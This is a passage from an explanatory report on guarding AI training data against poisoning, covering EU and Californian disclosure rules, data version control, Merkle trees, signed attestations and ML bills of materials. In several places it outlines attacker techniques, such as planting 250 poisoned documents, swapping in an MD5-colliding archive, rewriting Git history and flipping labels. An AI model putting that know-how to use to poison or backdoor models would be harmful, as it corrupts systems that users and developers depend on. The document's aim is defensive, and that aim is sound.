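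For scraped pages, developers list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) explains. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the form lets developers report sizes in broad ranges and requires very little information about licensed data.

The domain list is probably the most specific item on the form, but it does little against poisoning. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would fit on one obscure website, among the 90% of domains that a developer needn't name. If the attacker left comments on a large site instead, a reader couldn't learn anything about the comments from the site's name.

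The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027. During the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can now impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also demand documents, test models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

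The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, takes them as a sign that the office expects developers to have their paperwork ready, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a whistleblower may be the most likely person to reveal an omitted dataset. The office's evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

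Article 53 also requires developers to write technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how they selected and filtered it. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't. Even in this documentation, the Act requires developers only to describe the data, not to include hashes of it.

### High-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or forms part of a medical device. Developers must have data management procedures that cover where their data came from, how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and what biases it may contain. The data must suit the system's purpose and be as free of errors as possible.

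This goes further than Article 53 in two ways. National authorities can demand to see the datasets as well as the paperwork. Article 15 also explicitly mentions data poisoning and requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Developers can choose which measures to use, so they could use hashes and signed logs, or rely on filtering and tests.

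None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight national governments had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who offer generative AI to Californians, free or paid, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website, and again before any substantial update, which can include fine-tuning.

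The summary covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning and its purpose, and the dates of collection and first use (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed data, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. They can give a range for the size of a dataset that keeps changing. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

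California's AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. To enforce the law, the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money to do that.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, is trying to have the law blocked. A federal judge refused a temporary block on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the law still applies. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. Whether AB 2013 violates the US Constitution is a question for later, and the Institute for Law & AI expects the courts' approach to affect other AI transparency laws too.

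### Could an outsider detect tampering?

| | Who must act | What they record | Identifies exact files? | Who can check it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 elements, May 2026 | Nobody | 50 elements, ten on datasets | Yes, if the developer gives a usable dataset hash | Anyone with the record and the data | None |
| General SBOM elements, July 2026 | Nobody | Software components | Programs only | Anyone with the record and the software | None |
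| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Public summary of data sources | No | The public can read it, and the AI Office can demand more | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (from December 2027) | Developers of high-risk systems | Data's origin, preparation and possible biases | No | National authorities, which can see the data | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
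| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public summary on 12 topics | No | The public can read it, and the state can sue | None of its own |

No binding rule would let an outsider detect an intruder adding 250 poisoned documents to a web dataset after its developer has described it but before training. Neither public summary would need to change, because the sources, dates, approximate size and the EU's list of domains would stay the same. A national authority acting under Article 10 could ask for the files, but if nobody hashed the data at the time of training, it couldn't tell whether it had received the ones the developer used.

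The voluntary G7 list could, though only for somebody who has the data.

Outsiders struggle even with the simpler question of whether a developer used a particular source. In a copyright case against Google that a Budapest court referred to the EU's highest court, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had helped train Gemini. He therefore treated the questions about training as hypothetical. (An Advocate General advises the court, and the judges can disagree.)

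Court orders can make a company disclose more than either summary does, but a judge may still have to assess its answers by whether they sound plausible. Meta told copyright plaintiffs in California that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A list of files with their hashes, made during training, would have given both sides firmer evidence, though they would still have needed a way to check that the list was complete.

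### What developers have published

The best-known developers have disclosed very little about their training data. In December 2025, Open Future collected the descriptions of training data in the documentation for three new models. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in one 43-word sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Google's and Mistral's descriptions were somewhat longer and also mentioned synthetic data. None of the three developers named a dataset or gave the size of its training data.

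OpenAI's California summary is not much more specific. According to Popular AI, it groups data for all the company's systems under similar broad headings and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Readers would learn almost nothing about which data went into a particular model.

Blankvoort and colleagues made the first systematic check of the EU summaries in January 2026. They first searched the model pages, legal pages and technical reports of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. A wider search found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the EU form but did not claim to be one. The team scored all five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They defined "transparency" as clear, complete, consistent and correct information, and "usefulness" as people being able to find and understand it.

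| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Because Phi-4 came out in December 2024, Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a summary, so its low score is not evidence that it broke the law.

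A developer can score highly without disclosing much. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little information, and the scoring skips questions that don't apply. The team also graded the documents without checking them against the training data, so a false but well-organised document could have earned an A.

The summaries also don't always trace training data back through earlier models. SpeakLeash, a Polish-language project, says it built Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model. Mistral had published no summary, so anyone who wants to know what that model was trained on has to ask the company. Hugging Face's summary likewise gives no details of the earlier model behind SmolLM3.

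The small developers' results are evidence against the idea that the form is too hard to fill in. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if open-source groups can manage it, rich companies can too. That is a fair point about effort, but open-source groups have often published their data already, so they give up much less by describing it.

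All these figures date from before August 2026, when companies first faced fines for ignoring the rule. The January count is therefore a poor guide to how they behave now. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rule required. Open Future suspected that each company was waiting for another to publish first. Maynard, who has been collecting the summaries as developers file them, calls the form "deliberately modest" in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

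### The developers' objections

xAI has made the fullest case against disclosure. It says that knowing where to find good data is a trade secret, and that even a partial account of its sources would tell rivals what to collect. On this view, forcing the company to publish takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak.

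California replies that AB 2013 asks only for high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The district judge found, based on the early evidence, that xAI was unlikely to win. The appeals court may be less comfortable with the law, as one of its judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

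Open Future doubts that developers have much to hide, because it believes the big ones all pretrain on more or less the same public web text and would list nearly identical domains. That may be true of scraped pages, but it doesn't refute xAI's argument, because companies can still differ in which data they license, how they filter their data and the proportions in which they mix it.

Privacy and security are better reasons for withholding some details. Training data can include users' conversations, so a public list of files might expose the people in them. Publishing a hash for every file would not fully solve this, because anyone who can guess the exact text of a short record can hash the guess and look for a match. An attacker could also use a complete list of the websites a developer scrapes to choose where to plant text.

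Some demands may also be impossible to meet. A proposed California law, AB 412, would require developers to list the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on Techdirt in June 2026 that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against and that online copyright information is often missing or wrong.

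These are good arguments against publishing a detailed inventory, but they barely apply to publishing a single hash of the whole file list, which neither the EU nor California asks for. The hash would reveal no sources, sizes or personal data, and a developer can compute it without knowing who owns the data. It would commit the developer to one exact set of files, which an auditor could later check against the hash in private.

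### The decisions behind a dataset

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) thinks that current summaries of training data are vague and compares them to "transparency theater". But he doubts that more detailed summaries would fix the problem, because a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why somebody included the data or how anyone could object.

Orr's main example is web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which ones they save first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions. Orr adds that developers usually write their documentation afterwards, which makes improvised decisions look orderly and hides the fact that they could have chosen differently.

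Orr worries about bias and whose interests a dataset serves, but the same decisions also matter for poisoning. If a crawler prioritizes pages with many incoming links, an attacker can create links to a poisoned page. If an engineer loosens a filter because the corpus is too small, a list of sources would not show the change. An investigator who later finds poison in the corpus would want to know who made that change and what reason they gave.

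Publishing every such decision would be a mistake because an attacker who knows a filter's rules can write text that passes it. Written explanations are also hard to verify, since a developer can invent a respectable reason for almost anything. Both problems are smaller if the engineer who changes a filter or adds a source writes a dated note at the time, and the company keeps it with the data, accessible to auditors but not to the public.

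## How data version control detects changes to a dataset

Most software projects track changes with Git, a version control program. When a programmer finishes a change, Git saves a snapshot of the project, called a commit, with the programmer's name, the date and a message explaining the change. Each commit has a hash that depends on every file in the project and on the hash of the previous commit. If somebody altered a file in last year's commit, the hash of that commit and of every later one would change.

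Git works well for small text files such as source code, but badly for datasets, which can run to terabytes. Anyone who copies a Git project normally downloads every past version of every file, according to Hugging Face's *Xet*, a guide to the model-sharing site's storage system. If a project contains ten versions of a 45-gigabyte image collection, a new colleague might have to download 450 gigabytes to use the latest one.

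Data version control tools store data outside Git and put only a short text file containing its hash into Git. One of the best known is DVC (Data Version Control), a free program for small and medium-sized projects. lakeFS (2025), which makes version control software for much larger collections, took DVC over from Iterative.ai on 18 November 2025. The DVC project promised users that the program would stay open source and that existing projects would keep working. A package index at CERN listed DVC version 3.67.1 in April 2026, so releases seem to have continued.

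### Storing files under their hashes

Suppose a team is training a spam filter and has eight comments, each in its own file with a label such as "spam" or "useful". An engineer runs `dvc add comments`. DVC computes a 32-character hash of each file and stores the file in its cache, using the first two characters of the hash as the subfolder name and the other 30 as the file name. In current versions, the cache is at `.dvc/cache/files/md5/`, according to Mintlify's *data versioning*. Because the name depends only on the contents, DVC stores two identical files once.

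DVC then writes a manifest of the folder, which lists each file's path and hash, and hashes that list.

That hash goes into a pointer file, `comments.dvc`, which looks like this (the hash is a placeholder):

```yaml
outs:
- md5: 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592.dir
  size: 48210
  nfiles: 8
  path: comments
```

The engineer commits the pointer to Git and uploads the data to shared storage with `dvc push`. If a colleague goes back to this commit, Git restores the old pointer, and DVC fetches the files it refers to. If someone changes a label and adds the folder again, Git shows a new hash in the pointer, and the two file lists show which comment changed.

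Pointers stay small even when the data is large. In one DagsHub project, a 1.9-kilobyte *dvc.lock* file uses a single hash to identify a folder of 112,128 files totaling 45 gigabytes.

DVC can also record where data came from. When a team imports a dataset from another DVC project, the pointer stores that project's address and the exact Git commit. For a file imported from a website, DVC stores an ETag, a version label that the web server supplies. DVC still hashes the team's copy, but the ETag is weaker evidence about the original than a hash would be, because whoever runs the server can change the file and keep the old label.

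### Linking the data to the code that made it

A team rarely trains on data exactly as it arrived. In a file called `dvc.yaml`, engineers describe each processing stage by its command, its inputs and its outputs. DVC runs the stages and writes the resulting hashes to a second file, `dvc.lock`. A stage that filters the comments might produce this entry, again with placeholder hashes:

```yaml
stages:
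  filter:
    cmd: python filter.py comments clean
    deps:
    - path: comments
      md5: 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592.dir
    - path: filter.py
      md5: 7d793037a0760186574b0282f2f435e7
    params:
      params.yaml:
        quality_threshold: 0.4
    outs:
    - path: clean
      md5: 098f6bcd4621d373cade4e832627b4f6.dir
```

If an engineer lowers the quality threshold to 0.3, DVC reports that the stage is out of date and reruns it on request. Once the engineer commits the new lock file, Git's history shows the old and new thresholds, who made the change and any reason they gave. An investigator who finds poisoned data in the filtered dataset can work out whether it was already in the input or appeared during filtering.

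This only works for declared inputs, and the command is the only part of a stage that DVC requires. In the sample lock file in DVC's documentation, for example, the command runs the notebook `featurize.ipynb`, but the list of inputs contains only a data folder. If somebody edited the notebook, DVC would not mark the stage as out of date, although Git would record the edit if they committed it. A sealed environment like the AIBoMGen platform's, which gives the command access only to the declared inputs, would prevent such omissions.

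An auditor can check a stage by rerunning it and comparing the output hashes, but only if the code gives the same result every time. The documentation therefore advises against random numbers, clock times and anything that depends on the hardware. If a stage picks examples at random, each run gives a different hash, and the auditor can't distinguish tampering from chance. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, usually solves this.

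### Merkle trees

DVC's file list is flat, so to prove that one comment belongs to the dataset, the team has to hand over the whole list. A Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes in layers, makes the proof much shorter.

The eight comments have hashes H1 to H8. Joining H1 and H2 and hashing the result gives H12. Doing the same for the other pairs, then repeating the process with the new hashes, eventually leaves only one hash, the root. There are 15 hashes in all, and the asterisks mark the ones that change if somebody relabels comment 6 from "spam" to "useful".

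```
                      root*
               /                \
         H1234                    H5678*
        /     \                  /      \
     H12       H34           H56*        H78
    /   \     /   \         /    \      /   \
  H1    H2  H3    H4      H5     H6*  H7    H8
```

Only four hashes change:

- H6 = hash(comment 6 and its label)
- H56 = hash(H5, H6)
- H5678 = hash(H56, H78)
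- root = hash(H1234, H5678)

Two people with different copies can find the altered comment without comparing all eight. Their roots differ, so they compare the two hashes below. H1234 matches, which rules out the first four comments. They continue down the right-hand side in the same way until they reach H6.

Now suppose the team has published the root, and an auditor who has seen nothing else wants proof that comment 6 is in the dataset. The team sends the comment with its label, its position and three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The auditor hashes the comment to get H6, combines it with H5 to get H56, combines that with H78 to get H5678, and combines that with H1234. If the result equals the published root, the comment was in the dataset. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different comment and three hashes that lead to the same root. (Careful implementations also hash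 records and pairs in slightly different ways, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.)

Doubling the number of records adds one layer to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a dataset of N records needs log₂(N) hashes, rounded up. A dataset of eight records needs three hashes per proof, and a corpus of 260 million documents needs 28, or 896 bytes with SHA-256. The folder in the DagsHub project would need 17, whereas DVC's flat list for it must be larger than 7 megabytes.

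A developer can use such a proof to confirm that it holds a particular document without revealing the rest of the corpus. Proving that a document is absent is harder. The developer can sort the records by hash before building the tree, then show that the records on either side of where the document would be are adjacent. But the auditor also needs some assurance that the whole list is sorted. Neither kind of proof shows that the developer trained on this dataset and no other.

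### lakeFS, Git LFS and Hugging Face

The lakeFS software applies the same idea to collections of hundreds of millions of files. It sorts the files by path and divides the list into blocks called ranges. Each range has a hash that depends on the paths and contents of its files. A top-level list, called the meta-range, has a hash that depends on all the ranges. When someone changes a file, lakeFS rewrites one range and the meta-range and reuses the other ranges. The tree has only two layers, so its proofs would be longer than a full Merkle tree's, but finding the differences between two versions is fast.

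The company behind lakeFS estimates that each commit reuses at least 99% of the previous one's blocks. It simulated how file inventories from two partner organisations would divide into blocks and found that 5–20% of the blocks changed each day. At 20 commits a day, that is at most 1% per commit. The estimate covers only the lists of files, and a team that reprocesses its whole corpus at once would reuse far less. In a separate test on a repository modelled on a partner's 200 million files, lakeFS handled nearly 500,000 random lookups per second.

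lakeFS saves each file at a random address and never modifies it, though a cleanup can delete it. That guarantee applies to changes made through lakeFS. An administrator with direct access to the underlying cloud storage could overwrite a file at its existing address, and somebody would have to recompute its checksum to notice.

Git LFS (Large File Storage) is simpler and has no lock file linking inputs to outputs. Its pointer file contains the real file's SHA-256 hash and size, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. Git LFS stores a complete new copy whenever a file changes, so editing one line of the description inside an 8-gigabyte model file means uploading all 8 gigabytes again. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives this as a reason for replacing the system.

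The replacement, Xet, cuts files into chunks and uploads only the new ones. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) notes that people on the site often copy and slightly modify large files, which used to leave much of the stored data duplicated. According to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, Xet identifies each chunk by a hash based on BLAKE3, and nobody can modify a stored file's content. IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification, uses a Merkle tree to combine the chunk hashes in each storage container into one hash. Xet pointers also keep the SHA-256 hash from Git LFS, so people can still check a whole file with ordinary tools.

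| | What a saved version fixes | What somebody can still change | Hash used for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | The files whose hashes are in a Git commit | Git branches and history, and files in shared storage | MD5 |
| lakeFS | Every file in the repository at that commit | Branches, and files in the underlying cloud storage | A 32-character checksum (MD5 in the documented example) |
| Git LFS | The files whose pointers are in a Git commit | Git branches and history | SHA-256 |
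| Hugging Face datasets | The files at a given commit | The "main" branch and the history | SHA-256, plus a BLAKE3-based hash in Xet |

A dataset's name on Hugging Face does not identify a version. Downloads come from the dataset's "main" branch by default, according to a reply in the forum thread *How exactly does datasets versioning work?*, and the owner can update that branch at any time. Replacing "main" with a commit hash in the web address makes it point to one fixed version, as a user explains in *Permalink for repositories*. An ML-BOM that names a Hugging Face dataset should therefore include the commit hash.

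In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) also introduced Buckets, which keep no history. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* recommends them for training checkpoints, logs and intermediate files. This saves space, since ten checkpoints of a 5-gigabyte model take up 50 gigabytes, but an investigator would want these files after a poisoning attack. A team that uses Buckets should at least record the files' hashes somewhere else.

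Nobody seems to have counted how many AI developers version their training data. lakeFS says thousands of organisations use its software, including NASA, Bosch and the US Department of Energy, but its announcement doesn't include how many use it for training data.

### Edits, damaged copies and wrong versions

Version control is good at catching ordinary mistakes and unsophisticated tampering. If an employee quietly edits a label in the shared folder, the folder's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the pointer. However, the mismatch is only visible if someone recomputes the hash, and the tools often skip this step to save time.

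DVC doesn't check downloaded data by default, except when the data comes from Google Drive storage. For other storage, users have to turn on a setting called "verify" to make DVC recompute hashes when it fetches data, which may slow things down, according to DVC's *remote modify* documentation.

In the forum thread *How to identify data corruption?*, a user describes a file that only partly uploaded to Amazon's cloud storage. DVC later downloaded the shortened file without an error, and its status commands reported nothing wrong, even though the pointer contained the right hash. The user noticed only because their own code failed, which might not have happened if the file had been a table of text missing a few rows.

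DVC's default of leaving "verify" off is a poor choice for anyone worried about poisoning. Git always checks what it receives, and git-annex, another tool for managing large files with Git, made such checks its default to match Git, as described in *day 321 download verification*. Teams that use DVC for training data should turn on "verify" for every storage location.

DVC also keeps a small database of local files' hashes, timestamps and identifiers so that it doesn't have to hash unchanged files again. An intruder who edits a file in place and resets its timestamp may therefore get past a routine status check. Hashing every file from scratch on a machine the intruder doesn't control would expose the edit.

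Loading the wrong version of a dataset is probably a more common problem than any attack. A commit hash should prevent it, but the software that loads the data can have bugs. A fix proposed in Hugging Face's *github issues* in April 2026 addresses a case in which a user requests a particular version while offline, but the loading library returns whichever cached version changed most recently. In July 2025, another user reported to Hugging Face that version 4.0.0 of the same library returned different audio samples from earlier releases. File hashes alone may not reveal that kind of change, so a useful record also includes the version of the loading software.

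Some tools save time by hashing only part of the data. MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, computed its dataset fingerprint from a predictable sample until version 3.10.1, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10803* (2026), a security advisory. Someone who knew which rows were in the sample could change the others without changing the fingerprint. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity. That is fair for a label that helps researchers tell experiments apart, but the same flaw would be serious in a record meant to prove what a model was trained on.

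### MD5 and deliberate attackers

The DVC documentation lists MD5 as the only hash function the program supports for tracked data. MD5 is adequate for detecting accidental damage, because the chance that a corrupted file has the same 128-bit hash as the original is negligible. Whether it also detects deliberate tampering depends on whether the attacker wrote the original file.

MD5 still resists preimage attacks but not collision attacks, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59354* (2025), an advisory about another program that uses MD5. In a preimage attack, someone starts from a given hash and looks for a file that produces it. An intruder who wants to replace a legitimate file with a poisoned one faces this kind of problem, and nobody has a practical way to solve it for MD5. In a collision attack, the attacker creates both files and only has to make their hashes match, which anyone can do for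 MD5 on an ordinary computer.

A contractor who supplies labelled images could prepare two archives with the same MD5 hash, one clean and one poisoned, and deliver the clean one. The team inspects it, finds nothing wrong and commits the pointer. Later the contractor, or an accomplice with access to the shared storage, swaps in the poisoned archive. DVC will accept it even with "verify" switched on. Both files must contain some meaningless bytes, which are easy to hide in an image or an archive but harder to hide in plain text.

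Developers of Arvados, a data platform that also stores data under MD5 hashes, discussed the same weakness in Arvados' *Changing Keep hash algorithm*. One of them noted that the known attack affects only data crafted by the attacker, but agreed that MD5 was not a good long-term choice. When BJohnBraddock (2025) proposed marking some of DVC's MD5 calls as unrelated to security, the maintainer skshetry approved but thought the calls that hash actual data should not get that label.

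Until DVC supports a stronger hash function, a team can compute a SHA-256 hash of each file and commit the list to Git. Anyone who later fetches the data has to check it against that list separately, because DVC doesn't do this. Git LFS and Hugging Face don't have this collision problem with their data files, but Git has traditionally identified commits with SHA-1, which is also vulnerable to collisions.

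### Poison that version control misses

Version control cannot detect poisoning if the data was already poisoned when the team first committed it, as it would have been in the DeepSeek case. To guard against this, the team can filter and test the data before the first commit and, for datasets made of web links, compare the files with hashes from when the curator first saw them. Once somebody identifies a poisoned file, the team can search each version's file list for its hash, then use the lock files to see which later datasets and models it built from the affected versions.

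An attacker who controls both the data and the Git history can defeat the hashes. They alter a file, compute new hashes, rebuild every later commit and replace the project's history with the new one, so that the hashes match the altered data. Git allows this through an operation called a force-push, and a helper in the Hugging Face thread *Impossible to delete lfs files* warns that it overwrites a repository's history. Hugging Face also has a command that permanently squashes the whole history into one commit. A reply in *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* describes it as a method for advanced users. People can have an innocent reason to use it, because old versions take up paid storage.

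Keeping a recent commit hash somewhere an attacker can't reach, such as with an auditor, in a signed statement or in a public log, guards against tampering. Each commit's hash depends on the one before, so a single saved hash is enough to detect changes anywhere in the history up to that point. Restoring the original data requires a separate backup.

Changes are harder to detect in data that never existed as a fixed file. A large training run may draw examples from a dozen datasets at random, shuffle them and cut them into pieces just before the model reads them. Even if each dataset has a hash, the mixture, which was decisive in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, has none. If the sources are fixed, the developer can record their commits, the mixing code, the proportions and the random seed so that an auditor can regenerate the same sequence. DVC can also save the result of a database query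 as a file, which gives a constantly changing database a fixed version.

A live stream of web pages or user conversations can't be read again later, so the training program has to hash each batch as it reads it and add the hash to a log or a Merkle tree. The hashes take little space. At a million tokens per batch, the 260-billion-token run in Souly and colleagues' experiment would produce 260,000 hashes, or about 8 megabytes. But nobody can recover text from its hash, so a developer who wants to search for poisoned data later has to keep the batches too.

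## Signed records of who produced a dataset or model

If a developer leaves a dataset's hash with an auditor, the auditor can detect later changes, but a mismatch doesn't show who produced either version. For that, somebody has to sign. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition that includes staff from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends that developers publish three kinds of signed claim:

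- An integrity claim fixes the contents, for example that company A released a model with this hash.
- A provenance claim covers how A made the model: the process and its inputs.
- A property claim covers other facts about the model, such as its score on a test.

Readers of a signed record first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature. If a claim in the record turns out to be false, they trust the signer less. Signing therefore works best when the signer has a reputation to lose.

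### An attestation step by step

An attestation is a signed statement that a named process turned specific inputs into specific outputs. Take the filtering stage from the DVC example, in which `filter.py` turns a folder of comments into a cleaned one. An automated pipeline could attest to it like this:

1. The pipeline hashes the folder of comments and the filter program.
2. It runs the filter and hashes the cleaned folder.
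3. It writes a statement listing these hashes, the settings and its own name.
4. It signs the statement.
5. It records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones.
6. Before training starts, the training program hashes the folder it has received and compares the result with the statement. It also checks the signature, the log entry and whether the signer is on an approved list. If any check fails, it stops.

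Here is a shortened version of the statement, with placeholder hashes:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "clean", "digest": {"sha256": "2cf24dba..."}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {"quality_threshold": 0.4},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "comments", "digest": {"sha256": "185f8db3..."}},
        {"name": "filter.py", "digest": {"sha256": "486ea462..."}}
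      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "example-inc/data-pipeline"}}
  }
}
```

The outer structure, a subject and a claim about it, comes from in-toto, a framework for software supply chains. A pipeline's owner can also use in-toto to set rules about who may carry out each step and the order of the steps, as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) explain in *Atlas*.

The fields inside the claim come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). They cover who ran the process, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Engineers designed SLSA for building programs, but filtering a dataset or training a model also applies instructions to inputs to produce an output. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for models, and Spoczynski and colleagues report some early use in fine-tuning.

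Sigstore, a free service, handles the signature and the log. Traditionally, a company keeps one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything. With Sigstore, the pipeline or developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log stores the signature and certificate, so people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

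The log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name, because the signature leaves a public entry. However, someone at the company has to watch the log for entries that shouldn't be there.

### OpenSSF Model Signing and its users

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If a developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid.

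OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids this by putting one signature on a list of every file's hash. The Open Source Security Foundation published the format in June 2025, two months after Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The list can include datasets, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). Developers can sign through Sigstore or with their own keys. They can also use a certificate they issued themselves, but a stranger can learn very little from it about who they are.

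CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. Users should check the signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the file. *Sentry* (2025) checks datasets and models against signed hashes as they load into a graphics processor's memory.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Red Hat offers a tool that checks OMS signatures before a model starts running. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) found that people who download models still have to set up the checks by hand. Signing protects users from a model-sharing site altering a model only if they check the signature, so CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing "completely" eliminates this risk.

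They also need to check the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that involves templates, the text that software wraps around a user's request. The attack still worked when only the weights were signed. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but developers rarely do this on open model-sharing sites.

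*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers another gap, compressed models. People often shrink a model by rounding its weights, which changes the file's hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. To preserve the lineage, whoever converts the model has to sign the new file along with a statement identifying the original.

All these users sign finished models. Sigstore listed datasets as a later extension when it launched the software, and there is little evidence yet that publishers of large training datasets use the software.

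### How TAIBOM passes on trust and doubt

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ML-BOM in which each component has its own signed record. A training dataset's record contains its hash, source, licence and access time. Several datasets form a "data pack". The record of a training run refers to a data pack and to the training code, and the record of the weights refers to that run. A final record links the weights to the software that runs the model.

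A customer can follow these references from the finished product back to the datasets, checking a signature and a hash at each step. If any file has changed since its owner signed it, the check fails, and the customer has reason to doubt everything built from that file.

Doubt about a component can also extend to the products that depend on it. TAIBOM links training code to its software bill of materials and to public lists of known flaws. If researchers disclose a flaw in a library used for training, a program can follow these links to work out which models and products the flaw might affect.

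This works for software because the public lists give each flaw a standard number. TAIBOM has no equivalent for poisoned datasets. An investigator who learned that a dataset was poisoned could follow the references to the affected models, but all the signatures would still be valid. Safronov and colleagues leave withdrawing trust to future work. They also warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure", since the scheme assumes honest dataset providers and signers.

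The paper's comparison of TAIBOM with other formats is too favourable to TAIBOM. It says TAIBOM detects data poisoning, but comparing hashes only reveals changes made after signing. It also says SPDX cannot distinguish training data from test data, which SPDX 3.0 can do. The paper describes a software toolkit but reports no experiment.

For datasets too large to hash conveniently, the team suggests signing the hashes of a sample of the data. This would be a mistake where poisoning is a concern. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, an attacker who puts 250 poisoned documents in one block has a 99% chance that the block is not in the sample, and an attacker who knows which blocks were sampled can always avoid them.

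### Labels flipped before and after signing

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows how much the timing of a signature matters. Dahme used about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic to train a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle, and changed the labels on 48 of the recordings from "truck" to "car". The model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

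Dahme describes this as poisoning 0.5% of the data, but the training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack mislabelled 26% of them. The unchanged accuracy is also a little odd. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised most of them, failing to recognise nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by over two percentage points. The clean model may already have been confusing trucks with buses.

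The proposed defence starts after software has converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. A program builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of the sound file and spectrogram. It then signs the root. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and stops if it doesn't match the signed one.

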